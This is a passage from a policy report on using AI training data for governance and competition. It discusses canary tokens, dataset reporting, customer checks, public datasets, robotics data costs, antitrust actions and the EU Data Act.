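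Physical data might still prove to improve general reasoning, and the reported purchases of first-person video suggest that some frontier developers want to find out. To show that it does, a developer would have to publish a comparison of general models trained with and without such data, using the same amount of computation.

### Data as a point of oversight

If data were scarce and hard to move, governments could supervise AI by monitoring who gets the data. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes five ways to use data to govern AI. Data producers could add canary tokens, unique invented entries that reveal unauthorised training if a model later repeats them. Developers could filter dangerous material out of their training sets, report which datasets they use and protect those datasets from theft. Data sellers could check their customers'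 identities, as banks do.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues against rules based on a model's size because the largest models aren't always the most dangerous. It recommends assessing data and models together. For example, a small model trained on sensitive laboratory results could pose a risk that a limit on computing power would miss.

Data is much harder to control than advanced chips, however. A regulator can count chips and find the few companies that make them, but anyone can copy a dataset while the owner keeps the original. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Models can also generate substitutes for real data. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that generated data could weaken controls on both data and computing power, though they think it could also help make models safer.

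Customer checks could work for a small number of dangerous datasets that only a few laboratories can produce. They would be almost useless for kitchen video, because a refused buyer could record its own by handing out headbands and phones. Reporting requirements look more practical for ordinary real-world data, because they would at least help regulators trace where a model's training data came from.

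### Public datasets and competition rules

Governments can also reduce a data holder's advantage by paying for public alternatives. Open Future (2025) describes data as both abundant and scarce, because most generative models rely on the open web while access to restricted data gives some an advantage. The Protein Data Bank and the ERA5 weather archive made the same records available to everyone, so developers competed on their methods.

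Robotics has nothing comparable. According to Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours. At the Chinese prices above, 100,000 hours of teleoperation would cost about $7 million to $14 million, which a national research agency could afford. The agency should collect data at many sites and from many types of robot, and include records of failures, which companies are least likely to share.

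Competition authorities have so far looked closely at computing power and partnerships. In a January 2025 report on the deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic, FTC staff raised concerns about access to computing and engineers, the cost of changing suppliers, and the confidential information that cloud companies can obtain from their partners. In September 2025, a US court went further on data by ordering Google to share parts of its search index and some records of users' searches with qualified competitors.

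Forced sharing can help entrants, but Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that such rules can end up hurting customers. In the cleaning-robot example, the entrant accepted a $20 loss because it expected to earn $10 a year from what it learned. If it had to give that knowledge to its rival, it would have no reason to offer the low price. A regulator can limit this problem by requiring a company to share only what it collected before the rule was announced, though the company may then expect the regulator to do the same again.

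Companies that use AI but don't build it may need less protection. Firooz (2026) presents an economic model in which widespread AI use lets smaller firms take market share from large ones, even when firms can add their own data. The model covers companies that use AI, so it can't show whether the market for frontier models will become less concentrated.

The EU's Data Act takes a narrower approach. It gives customers the right to share their machines' data, which helps small repair and software companies compete. But it excludes gatekeepers from this sharing, which closes the easiest route to the data for some of the few companies with enough money and computing power to challenge an established robot maker. It also bans using the data to build competing machines, which protects that maker further. The Act will probably increase competition in services for robots more than in the robots themselves.
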